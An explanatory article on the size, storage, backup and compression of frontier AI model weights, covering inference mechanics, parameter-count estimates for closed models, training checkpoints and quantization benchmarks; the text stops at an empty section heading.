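# Backing Up and Running Frontier AI Models, and What Destroying a Datacenter Removes

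## What does a datacenter hold that makes up an AI capability?

An AI datacenter is a building or campus full of computers whose chips specialize in the arithmetic of AI models. Companies use these sites to develop new models and to run finished ones for customers. Fires, wars and proposals for sabotage have raised the question of how much AI a country or company loses when such a site is destroyed. The answer depends on whether "the AI" means the file that holds a model, the machines that run it, or the means of making a better one.

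### Weights, and where they come from

The leading AI models are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes a neural network as layers of small processing nodes with connections of varying strength between them. Each strength is an adjustable number called a parameter. The weights are all the parameters of a trained model, stored as files. During training, a program sets the parameters by running an example through the network, measuring how far the output is from the target, adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this with the next example.

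Pre-training, the first and most computing-intensive stage of training, runs billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, with less computing and much more human labor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting model is a set of files containing its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, focuses on protecting the weights because they encode the model's core capabilities and are the product of the investment in data, algorithms and computing.

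Inference is running the trained model to get output from it, as happens when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip. A language model takes in a string of tokens, which are units of text about the size of a short word or part of one, and produces further tokens.

### The chips and the arithmetic

Training and inference both run on accelerators, chips built for this kind of arithmetic. The most familiar is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Reading or generating one token takes about 2 FLOP for every parameter the token uses, one multiplication and one addition. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) calls this the standard approximation. It omits some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text, but it is accurate enough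 for order-of-magnitude estimates.

Each token uses only some of the weights in most large models, because these models now use a design called mixture of experts. One example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented in July 2026 as the world's largest open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download, according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*. K3's model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters in total. Nearly all of its layers contain 896 sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only 16 of them, plus two that every token shares. The parameters that help produce a given token, called active parameters, number 104 billion, or under 4% of the total.

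By the 2-FLOP rule, K3 uses about 208 billion FLOP per token. It would need 5.6 trillion if it used every parameter. The average request in late 2025 had about 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 response tokens, according to figures from OpenRouter, a model marketplace. K3 would need roughly 1.2 quadrillion FLOP to handle a request of that size.

Keeping only the active 4% of parameters in memory and the rest on disk doesn't work well, because the next token may need different experts. Total parameters therefore determine how much memory a model needs, and active parameters determine how much arithmetic it does.

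The memory also has to be fast. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a current Nvidia rack of 72 GPUs, each GPU can read its own memory at 8 terabytes per second, while data from the neighboring processor's memory arrives at an effective 185 gigabytes per second, about forty times slower. Operators who want quick answers put the whole model into accelerator memory and spread it over several GPUs if it doesn't fit on one.

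### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot. The first step happened before the question arrived: a server read the weights from storage and copied them into accelerator memory. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) finds that the time for this copying rises in direct proportion to the size of the files. For a small model with 1.8 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, the server moves 3.6 gigabytes. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the files come to 805 gigabytes, and Zhu and colleagues spread them over four GPUs that held 217 gigabytes each. (The sum exceeds the size of the files because each GPU keeps its own copy of some shared weights, and because the layout that suits the chip is less compact than the one on disk.)

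Loading is slower than it needs to be. Standard software took 45 to 67 seconds to load V4-Pro even with the files already in the server's ordinary memory. *FlashBoot* describes a method that copies the model from GPUs that already hold it to other machines in the same rack, filling eight of them at once in about a third of a second. These are a company's measurements of its own system, and they cover only moving the weights. A complete start also includes other preparation. *InstantInfer* (2026) reports that it takes around 300 seconds for models above 400 billion parameters, and *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) finds that loading the weights accounts for only 5–11% of the wait. With working hardware and the files at hand, a large model starts in minutes.

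When the question arrives, the server splits it into tokens and processes them all together to get a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains that these steps can't run in parallel because every new token depends on all the tokens before it. The loop stops when the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

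The server stores intermediate results for each earlier token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them on every turn of the loop. These results are two lists of numbers per layer (a "key" and a "value"), and together they form the KV cache, the working memory of the conversation. Kwon and colleagues calculate that OPT, an older model with 13 billion parameters, needs about 800 kilobytes of cache per token (2 lists × 5,120 numbers × 40 layers × 2 bytes), or up to 1.6 gigabytes for a single request of 2,048 tokens. On a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, a model of that size took up about 65% of the space, and the KV cache for all current requests took up close to 30%. The cache grows with every additional user and page of text, and *GraniKV* (2026) describes it as the dominant use of accelerator memory in commercial service.

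When the answer is complete, the server frees that memory for someone else, unless the operator keeps a cache for a while in case the same text comes back. Operators often do this, and Kimi reports a cache hit rate above 90% for coding work on its own service. *Building py-kvcache* (2026) studies how to hold the cache on solid-state drives outside the GPU. A cache only saves time, because anyone who has the weights and the text of the conversation can compute it again.

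Serving a model does not change its weights. Kwon and colleagues describe the weights as static during serving, and their memory management scheme relies on this. A copy from last month is therefore as good as the one now running, provided that the developer hasn't switched versions since.

That proviso matters because developers do continue training. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that three extra weeks of training raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defense before the French company Mistral published the weights. A copy made before those three weeks would have been a slightly worse model. The weights are also only part of the product. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, filters and web access, so a company that saved only the weights would have to rebuild the rest.

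### Three things to lose

All this suggests keeping three things apart when asking what a datacenter holds.

The stored model is the weights and the software needed to load them, whether or not anything is running.

Running capacity is how much work the available hardware can get from a model per hour. OpenRouter reported traffic of about 2 trillion tokens a day in 2025. Serving that traffic takes 4 × 10²³ FLOP a day if the models have 100 billion active parameters, which *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* describes as an overestimate for the open-weight models of early 2026. A second copy of the weights doesn't increase running capacity unless there are idle accelerators to load it on.

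Development capacity is what it takes to train better models: hardware, data, code and people. Much of it is held outside datacenters. A later RAND report counts algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind better models, among the most valuable assets in the field. It notes that the computing needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of that know-how is in code and some is in researchers' heads. A stored model can also help with development through distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. Distillation spreads existing abilities cheaply, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that it needs a stronger model to learn from and so cannot directly advance the frontier.

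Real sites hold these in very different proportions. A datacenter that only serves K3 to paying customers, for example, holds a great deal of running capacity. Kimi recommends linked groups of 64 or more accelerators for this one model, and a busy site would have many such groups. Each group needs its own copy of the stored model, so the site holds many copies, but they add almost nothing because the public can download the same files. The site's development capacity may be little more than chips that somebody could use for training.

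A site in the middle of a training run contains development capacity in use, including tens of thousands of accelerators, the training data and the code. The model there is unfinished and its weights change at every step, so, unlike with a finished model, an old copy is not as good as the current one. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given moment, usually together with the state of the optimizer (the running record from which the training program works out its next adjustment). If the machines fail, training can resume from the last checkpoint, but the work since then is lost. The harm from losing the whole site would depend heavily on whether anyone had copied the checkpoints elsewhere.

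A drive in a safe can hold a frontier model's complete weights and the software to load them, but it cannot run the model. Once someone connects the drive to suitable accelerators, they can run the same model as the original, even after years in storage.

### Two intuitions

A common intuition is that destroying the machines destroys the AI. A model can't do anything if nobody can run it, and the machines that run the largest models are expensive and packed closely together. The weights of closed models, which developers keep private, may well be stored in the same building. In *Security*, a talk on protecting datacenters and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that weights tend to be kept in datacenters, that some copies are still on researchers' own computers, and that labs will probably cut back until the only copies are in datacenters. She also argued that a setback could become permanent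 once AI models do most of the work of AI research, because progress might then be so quick that a leading project that lost days, weeks or months to sabotage would never catch up. She added that nobody knows how long it would have. She was mostly discussing theft and covert interference, so her argument only partly applies to destroying a building. The same idea still underlies Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

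The opposite intuition is that destroying a datacenter achieves nothing, because a file of a few terabytes can be anywhere. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) observes that weight files run to terabytes and that copying them would be trivial for anyone with unrestricted access. The article is warning about theft, but the owner has the same access and can make backups. K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, a modest amount of storage for a company or even a hobbyist. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. *InstantInfer* lists recovery from crashes and disasters among the ordinary reasons for starting a model on fresh hardware, along with updates and sudden bursts of demand.

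To some extent these two camps are discussing different things, one the capacity to run and develop models and the other the stored model. They also disagree about the facts: whether a copy of the weights exists outside the destroyed site, how soon its owner can find enough accelerators to run it, and how long the next, better model would be delayed.

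## How large are frontier models?

A smaller model file is easier to back up in a second location. The number of parameters and the number of bits per parameter determine the file's size.

File size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The 8 is there because a byte contains 8 bits. For round numbers, in terabytes (TB) of a trillion bytes each, the formula gives:

| Parameters | 16 bits each | 8 bits each | 4 bits each |
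|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 1 TB | 0.5 TB |
| 3 trillion | 6 TB | 3 TB | 1.5 TB |
| 10 trillion | 20 TB | 10 TB | 5 TB |

For years developers mostly published weights at 16 bits per parameter. Many now publish them at 8 or about 4 bits, which stores each parameter less precisely. Precision can affect file size as much as parameter count does. A model with 10 trillion parameters at 4 bits is a smaller file than one with 3 trillion at 16 bits.

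### Kimi K3, worked through

Most of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters are stored in the MXFP4 format. Each parameter takes 4 bits, and every group of 32 parameters shares an 8-bit scale, a multiplier that sets the range of values the group can take. The average is therefore (32 × 4 + 8) ÷ 32 = 4.25 bits per parameter. At that rate, 2.8 trillion parameters take 2.8 trillion × 4.25 ÷ 8 bytes, or about 1.49 TB.

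The official files take up roughly 1.56 TB, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*. The extra 5% comes from parts of the model that Moonshot AI left at higher precision. VESSL's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, a converted version of K3, lists all 249,694 blocks of weights in the original. Only the experts that the model selects for each token are in 4-bit form. The higher-precision parts are the attention layers (which relate tokens to one another), the experts that every token shares, the image-processing parts and the output layer.

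The inventory and the model card give enough detail to calculate the file size from its parts. VESSL counted 247,296 blocks in the selectable experts, which equals 896 experts × 92 layers × 3 blocks. Kimi lists an expert's dimensions as 3,584 by 3,072, which implies about 11 million parameters per block. The selectable experts therefore hold 2.72 trillion parameters, or 1.45 TB at 4.25 bits per parameter.

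Each token uses 16 selectable experts in each of 92 layers. These experts account for about 49 billion of K3's 104 billion active parameters, so about 55 billion must lie outside the selectable experts. VESSL doesn't state the precision of these 55 billion parameters. If they are stored at 16 bits each, they take up 0.11 TB and bring the total to 1.56 TB. This matches the reported size, which suggests that the 16-bit assumption is right. About 2% of K3's parameters would then take up 7% of the file.

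In *DeepSeek releases V4 preview models*, Willison judged DeepSeek-V4-Pro to be the largest open-weight model when its preview came out. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Zhu and colleagues give the size of its files as 805 gigabytes, which would be 4.03 bits per parameter. That leaves hardly any room for scales or for parts at higher precision, so they may have counted in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger than decimal ones. In that case the files come to about 864 decimal gigabytes, or 4.3 bits per parameter. Either way, V4-Pro takes up a little over half as much space as K3.

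### Newer open models

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, is the same size. Moonshot AI released its weights in early November 2026, and Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it the same total and active parameter counts as K3. Moonshot rounds the total to 3 trillion. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes it as an upgrade of K3 that used much more computing in post-training. Post-training changes the values of the parameters without adding more.

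The files for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* may not be the same size as K3's, however. The download page has an "8-bit precision" tag, which would mean about 2.8 TB if taken literally. But software often packs two 4-bit values into one 8-bit slot, so the weights could still be 4-bit.

No larger open model seems to have appeared by then. The closest in size is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active, according to NVIDIA. At 4.25 bits per parameter, it would take up about 1.3 TB. Mistral Large 4, which Stanciuc puts at 1 trillion parameters, would take up about 0.5 TB at the same precision.

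Newer models can also be smaller than the ones they replace. In September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters, about a third as many as V4-Pro. The company reports that V4.1-Flash beats V4-Pro on benchmarks and says that outside testers also found it better. On September 14 DeepSeek started sending all customer requests for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash, until a larger V4.1 model is ready. At 4.25 bits per parameter, V4.1-Flash would be less than 0.3 TB. File size is therefore a poor guide to capability, at least between models of different generations.

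### Estimating closed models from price and speed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the parameter counts of their leading models, so outsiders have tried three ways to estimate them from what customers can observe.

The oldest estimate relies on price and speed. A bigger model generally needs more memory traffic and arithmetic for each token, so it is slower and more expensive to serve. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) applied this reasoning to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100–150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. The original GPT-4 cost $60, and GPT-4 Turbo, an intermediate version, cost $30 and ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second.

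Erdil then modeled the cost of serving GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on Nvidia H200 chips at $3 per chip per hour. A model had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size to comfortably exceed 100 tokens per second at OpenAI's price. He put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, so he estimated GPT-4o at about 200 billion, though he warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. He guessed that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slower and more expensive, had around 400 billion.

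Frontier models had become smaller. Erdil attributed this to a surge in demand after GPT-4, which gave developers strong reasons to train smaller models for longer and to distill large models into cheaper ones. He didn't expect this to last, and gave 80% odds that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4.

Estimating a model's size from its price requires knowing the seller's profit margin, the hardware, and the number of requests the seller handles at once, none of which outsiders know. The method has also become less accurate as models have come to use a smaller share of their parameters per token. Metro Libre reports that Moonshot AI charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, the same price OpenAI charged for GPT-4o in late 2024. Erdil's conversion from price to size would therefore give about 200 billion parameters for K3.1 Pro, a fourteenth of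 the real number.

### Estimating closed models from obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall, rather than from its price. Better training can improve reasoning without adding parameters. But a model can't work out the founding year of a provincial university by reasoning, so if it gives the right year, it must have stored it in its parameters. Since each parameter can hold only a few bits, a model that recalls more obscure facts should have more parameters.

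Li compiled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The easy ones are ordinary trivia, while the hard ones come mostly from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from records of little-known computer scientists. For each scientist, the model has to name their field and one real paper, system, institution or co-author. Li tested 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line showing that each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. He estimates the size of a closed model by finding the parameter count on the line that matches its score.

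Two findings support the method. In mixture-of-experts models, the scores follow total parameters, which determine file size, more closely than active parameters. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li also found no clear increase over time in how many facts models of a given size store. Such an increase would make a line fitted to older models misleading.

The method is still imprecise. When Li left each open model out in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions fell within a factor of two of the actual size and 86% within a factor of three. His 90% band runs from the estimate divided by about 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by about 3.2. He estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters (1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has about 3.5 trillion (1.1 to 11.2 trillion).

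Even these wide bands may be too narrow for the largest models. Li notes that the estimates above about 1 trillion parameters rest on only two open models. His line stops at 1.6 trillion, the largest size he could check, and he extends it to three times that size to estimate GPT-5.5. K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are both larger than 1.6 trillion, so testing them would show whether the line stays straight.

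Refusals can also make the estimates too low, because a model that declines to answer gets no credit, even if the fact is in its weights. Li estimates about 890 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5 but only about 240 billion for the later Opus 4.8. He doesn't believe the model shrank. The later versions decline far more often, and he treats the figures for such models as lower bounds.

### The dispute over GPT-5.5

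In an early version of his paper, from April 2026, Li estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters, and the number spread widely online. Benjamin and Lawrence reran his code and found two important faults, publishing their results as *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*.

One problem was that Li's code raised negative scores to zero, although he wrote that he let them stand. He deducted a point for every wrong answer, and small models give many wrong answers, so their scores on the harder tiers should have been negative. Raising these scores to zero lifted the average for models under 1 billion parameters from about −0.39 to about 0.05. The average for models above 500 billion parameters rose only from 0.51 to 0.57.

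Changing the scores of the smallest models also changes the estimated size of GPT-5.5. Raising the low end of the fitted line flattens it, and on a flatter line the same gain in score implies a much larger gain in size. Benjamin and Lawrence report slopes at which ten extra points of score multiply the estimated size by about 4.8 with the floor and about 2.3 without it. The floor inflated the estimates most for the best closed models, because they score higher than nearly all the open ones.

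The other fault was in the questions. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, most of them hard. Many of the researchers in the questions share a name with another researcher in the same field. One question is which country Cape Simpson is in. The expected answer is Greenland, but there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and the Antarctic.

Correcting both faults lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence say they are quite uncertain about the new figure, and they take the size of the drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to scoring choices. They still think the core idea is sound, and their reruns confirmed that factual recall rises steadily with parameter count in open models.

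Li's current version gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. It no longer deducts points for wrong answers, so the floor makes no difference, and it leaves out 89 ambiguous questions. Three ways of scoring nearly the same test have now produced estimates of 9.7, 4.7 and 1.5 trillion. The 9.7 trillion estimate can be set aside because it depended on a floor that Li had said he wasn't using. There is little reason to prefer either of the other two, and 1.5 trillion is also the low end of Li's own range, so GPT-5.5 could well be smaller than K3.

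### A floor from famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates only a model's minimum size. It uses 37 texts that nearly every developer's training data contains, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Nikolić gives a model a fragment of 4 to 24 tokens and asks for the next word, repeating this at 100 random places in each text for each fragment length. Larger models have memorized more, so they get more of the words right.

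Nikolić calibrated the test on 19 open models that use all their parameters for every token. He calculates two lower bounds on the target model's size and takes the higher one. For the first, he halves the size that the fitted curve predicts, because every prediction in his checks on the 19 models was within a factor of two of the true size. The second is the size of the largest of those models that the target model clearly beats.

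For 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the resulting lower bound never exceeded the true size, but some bounds were very loose, such as 111 billion parameters for a model with 1 trillion. Nikolić's lower bounds are 111 billion for GPT-5.4 and 433 billion for Claude Opus 4.6. Li's central estimates, 1.1 trillion for GPT-5.4 and 1.6 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6, are compatible with these bounds. Nikolić's results are good evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 isn't a small model, but they are little help in estimating how large it could be. The largest of his 19 reference models has 405 billion parameters, so outperforming all of them can't show that a model is larger than that.

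### The range in terabytes

Developers of closed models generally don't say how many bits they use per parameter either, so GPT-5.5's file size is more uncertain than its parameter count.

| Parameters in GPT-5.5 | At 4.25 bits | At 8 bits | At 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 trillion (Benjamin and Lawrence; bottom of Li's band) | 0.8 TB | 1.5 TB | 3 TB |
| 4.7 trillion (Li's current estimate) | 2.5 TB | 4.7 TB | 9.4 TB |
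| 15.1 trillion (top of Li's band) | 8 TB | 15.1 TB | 30.2 TB |

The extremes differ by a factor of nearly 40. This matters little for whether somebody could keep a spare copy, because even 30 TB, about 20 times the size of K3's files, would fit on a few large hard drives. Li's table of major closed models has no estimate for OpenAI models newer than GPT-5.5, such as GPT-6 Astra. The history of GPT-4o and V4.1-Flash is a reason not to assume that newer models are bigger.

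### Checkpoints that can resume training

All these figures are for the weights alone. A checkpoint that can resume training is several times larger, because of the optimizer's state.

Adam, the best-known optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter. One tracks the direction in which recent examples have pushed the parameter, and the other tracks how strongly they have pushed it. Developers commonly store each average as a 32-bit number, which takes 4 bytes. They also keep a 32-bit master copy of the parameter, because a single adjustment is often too small to register in a 16-bit number. Adding the 16-bit copy used for the model's computations brings the total to 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter. Some newer optimizers, such as Muon, keep only one running average, which reduces the total to 10 bytes.

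At 10 to 14 bytes per parameter, a full checkpoint of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is 28 to 39 TB. That is 18 to 25 times the size of K3's published files, and 5 to 7 times the size of the weights alone at 16 bits. If GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, its full checkpoint would be 47 to 66 TB. These are estimates from common practice, and a developer who stores the optimizer's running averages at lower precision would need less.

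The published K3 files contain none of this extra information. Moonshot AI trained K3 with quantization-aware training from the start of post-training, simulating 4-bit weights so that the model would tolerate them. This kind of training normally keeps updating a more precise copy of the weights. The 4-bit file is a rounded version of that copy, and nobody can recover the precise weights or the optimizer's averages from it. Anyone can train K3 further from the public files with a fresh optimizer, but only someone with a full checkpoint could continue Moonshot AI's run from where it stopped.

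## How far can the weights be compressed before the model gets worse?

A file of weights can shrink in two ways without losing any parameters. Lossless compression, like zipping a document, lets the owner restore every bit of the original. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits and permanently discards the rest, so the model's answers get worse if it removes too much precision.

### Lossless compression

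The usual 16-bit format is BF16, which works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent (the power of two, which sets the number's rough size), and seven give the mantissa (the digits after the leading 1). For example, 0.01171875 is 1.5 × 2⁻⁷.

Eight bits can express 256 different exponents, but Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, found that only about 40 occur in trained weights, and that most of those are rare. Finn, in *In search of wasted bits*, measured open models from many developers and found that the distribution of weight sizes peaks sharply between 2⁻⁷ and 2⁻⁶, or roughly 0.008 to 0.016. *To Compress or Not?* attributes this peak to the distribution of weights that the random steps of training produce.

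Predictable values take less space to record. If half of all weights had the same exponent, a program could record that exponent with a single bit and use longer codes for the rarer ones. The lowest average number of bits that any such code can reach is the entropy:

Entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of weights with a given exponent, and the sum runs over all exponents. For BF16 weights the result is about 2.6 bits, compared with the 8 bits the format uses to store the exponent. The sign and the mantissa are close to random, so they need all their bits. A weight therefore needs at least 1 + 7 + 2.6 = 10.6 bits, about a third less than 16.

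DFloat11, Zhang and colleagues' method, gets close to this limit with about 11 bits per weight. It reduced Llama-3.1-405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, from 812 to 551 gigabytes, and the output stayed identical bit for bit. Other BF16 models should shrink by about the same proportion. Finn compared models from four labs, the largest about a hundred times the size of the smallest, and found that the entropy of their exponents varied by only about 0.05 bits.

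Lossless compression saves less when weights are stored in fewer bits. Finn estimates that 8-bit weights carry about 6.5 bits of information, so a perfect code would save about 20%. In *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components*, Heilper and Singer (2025) compressed an 8-bit version of Llama-3-70B to 83% of its size. Finn estimates that 4-bit formats already use about 93% of their space for information. Heilper and Singer found the 4-bit values nearly random, so only the scale factors stored with them shrank. In a 4-bit version of DeepSeek-R1, these scales made up a tenth of the 395-gigabyte file and compressed to 55% of their size, which saved 5% overall.

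By contrast, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* that plain 4-bit weights could shrink by a factor of 6 to 10 with no loss. This is probably because these plain formats have no separate scale for each block of weights. Most weights then round to the same few values, and the file compresses well because rounding has already destroyed most of the information. For formats with such scales, Tan and colleagues find that files are only 1.1 to 1.3 times as large as the limit for lossless compression.

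K3's experts take up 1.45 TB and are stored in a format with scales. The other 0.11 TB seems to be in 16-bit form. Shrinking the experts by 7% and the rest by a third would bring K3 from 1.56 TB to about 1.42 TB.

Lossless compression can save more space when backing up a model in training. Heilper and Singer compared successive 16-bit checkpoints of Amber, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and recorded only which bits had changed. Late in training, these differences compressed to as little as 38% of their original size. A developer with an earlier checkpoint at a second site could therefore send much less data for each new one.

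### Rounding a few numbers by hand

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value from a short list. In MXFP4, K3's format, the list is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Each block of weights shares a scale, which must be a power of two.

As a small example, a block could contain just the four weights 0.70, −0.18, 0.30 and −0.03. A scale of 0.125 works because 0.70 ÷ 0.125 = 5.6, just inside the range of the list. The program divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result to the nearest value on the list and stores that value in 4 bits. It restores a weight by multiplying the stored value by the scale.

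| Weight | Divided by 0.125 | Stored value | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5.6 | 6 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| −0.18 | −1.44 | −1.5 | −0.1875 | −0.0075 |
| 0.30 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| −0.03 | −0.24 | 0 | 0 | +0.03 |

The root-mean-square error is about 10% of the root-mean-square weight. The smallest weight was rounded to zero because it shares a scale with a weight more than 20 times its size.

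NVFP4, another 4-bit format, can reduce the error because its scales aren't limited to powers of two. It could use a scale of about 0.117, which maps 0.70 to 6 and lowers the typical error to about 7%. It also has one scale for every 16 weights, twice as many as MXFP4, which raises storage from 4.25 to 4.5 bits per weight. *QATFactory* (2026) notes that MXFP4's larger blocks and coarser scales can make a model's quality harder to preserve.

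Two bits allow only four values, which for this block would be −0.70, −0.23, 0.23 and 0.70 if evenly spaced. Rounding to them raises the typical error to about 28%, and −0.03 becomes −0.23.

### Making the errors cancel

A layer of the network multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the results, so errors in individual weights do little harm if they cancel out in the sum. GPTQ (Frantar et al., 2023) uses this by rounding the weights in order and, after each one, adjusting the remaining weights to compensate for the error. It works out the adjustments from a small sample of text, which shows which inputs tend to rise and fall together.

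Suppose the first two inputs in the example are always equal, so that their contribution to the output depends only on the sum of their weights, 0.70 − 0.18 = 0.52. Plain rounding gives 0.75 − 0.1875 = 0.5625, which is 0.0425 too high. GPTQ compensates for the 0.05 that rounding added to the first weight by lowering the second from −0.18 to −0.23, which rounds to −0.25. The sum is now 0.50, which is 0.02 too low, although the second weight is further from its original value than with plain rounding.

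Another remedy is to mix the weights with a reversible transformation before rounding, so that extreme values don't dominate their blocks. *KBBQ* (2026) tested one such transformation on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters in two 4-bit formats, rounding the models' intermediate results as well as their weights. The transformation raised average scores by 0.5 to 7.1 points over plain rounding. Plain rounding can therefore make a small model noticeably worse even at 4 bits.

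These methods work on a finished model. Quantization-aware training instead trains the model with rounded weights. *AllotNet* (2026) describes the usual procedure. At each step, the program calculates the model's output with rounded weights, so the measured error includes the damage from rounding. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, and so appears to have no effect on the error. The program therefore ignores the rounding when it calculates how to adjust the weights. It applies the adjustments to a precise copy of the weights, where they can accumulate. In the example, 0.30 rounds to 0.25. If many small adjustments push the precise weight past 0.3125, the rounded weight jumps to 0.375.

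Moonshot AI used this method on K2 Thinking before using it on K3. According to InfoQ (2025), models that reason at length before answering typically get worse when quantized because their outputs are so long. K3 adapted to 4-bit weights throughout its post-training, so the 4-bit file is the finished model rather than a reduced copy.

### Where quality starts to fall

Large models lose little quality at 4 bits per weight, and often little at 3. At 2 bits they lose a lot, unless they are retrained after rounding. The table gives scores out of 100. Its bit counts are nominal, since most of these methods keep some parts of the model at higher precision.

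| Model and test | Before | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, science questions (GPQA) | 60.5 | 59.1 | 60.0 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, competition math (AIME 2024) | 57.9 | 53.3 | 54.6 | 31.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, average of eight tests | 72.7 | – | 70.9 | 58.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, science questions (GPQA), retrained | 88.8 | – | – | 86.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, recall of facts, retrained | 21.8 | – | – | 16.9 |

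The DeepSeek figures come from *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (2025), which uses DeepSeek's own 8-bit service as its baseline, not a 16-bit model. The model's average score across all tests fell by 1.35% at 4 bits, 1.85% at 3 bits and 14.66% at 2 bits. With a scheme that mixes precisions, it fell by only 0.30% at about 3 bits. The differences between the 3-bit and 4-bit versions are too small to mean much, because scores on the math test varied by 3 to 6 points between runs.

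VESSL's conversion of K3 is a direct test of how much the choice of 4-bit format matters. It changed the experts from MXFP4 to a format with one scale for every 128 weights, and all four benchmark scores were within two standard errors of the published ones. On GPQA, for instance, the converted model scored 92.9 and the original 93.5, with a margin of error of 3.6 points, so a loss of a point or two could have gone unnoticed. AMD reports that MXFP4 is nearly lossless on very large models and does more damage to smaller ones, which is encouraging for compressing a model of K3's size.

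The Mixtral figures are from *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), which also tested giving some experts more bits than others. With this method, the score stayed at 68.4 at an average of 2.5 bits and fell to 62.6 at 2 bits, about 4 points higher than when every expert got 2 bits. At 1.75 bits, the score was 59.0.

The rounding method can matter as much as the number of bits. When *MC#* (2025) compressed the same model with GPTQ, the model averaged 69.1 at 3 bits and 42.7 at 2 bits. The 2-bit average is 16 points below that of the uniform 2-bit version in the table.

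An average score can also hide which abilities got worse. *GEMQ* (2026) compressed DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a model with 15.7 billion parameters, to 2 bits per weight, and the model's average score fell from 64.2 to 53.8. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, fell much further, from 54.9 to 28.6, which is close to the 25 expected from guessing.

*ProQuant* (2026) finds that long calculations can suffer even more than knowledge. With an earlier method at 2.5 bits, one model fell from 88.2 to 81.3 on a version of MMLU, but from 95.4 to 51.8 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On grade-school math, it fell only from 96.4 to 93.9. This may be because solutions to hard problems are long, and an early mistake spoils everything after it. *ProQuant*'s method does better, with an average of 67.3 at 1.5 bits on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion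 parameters.

### Training the model again after rounding

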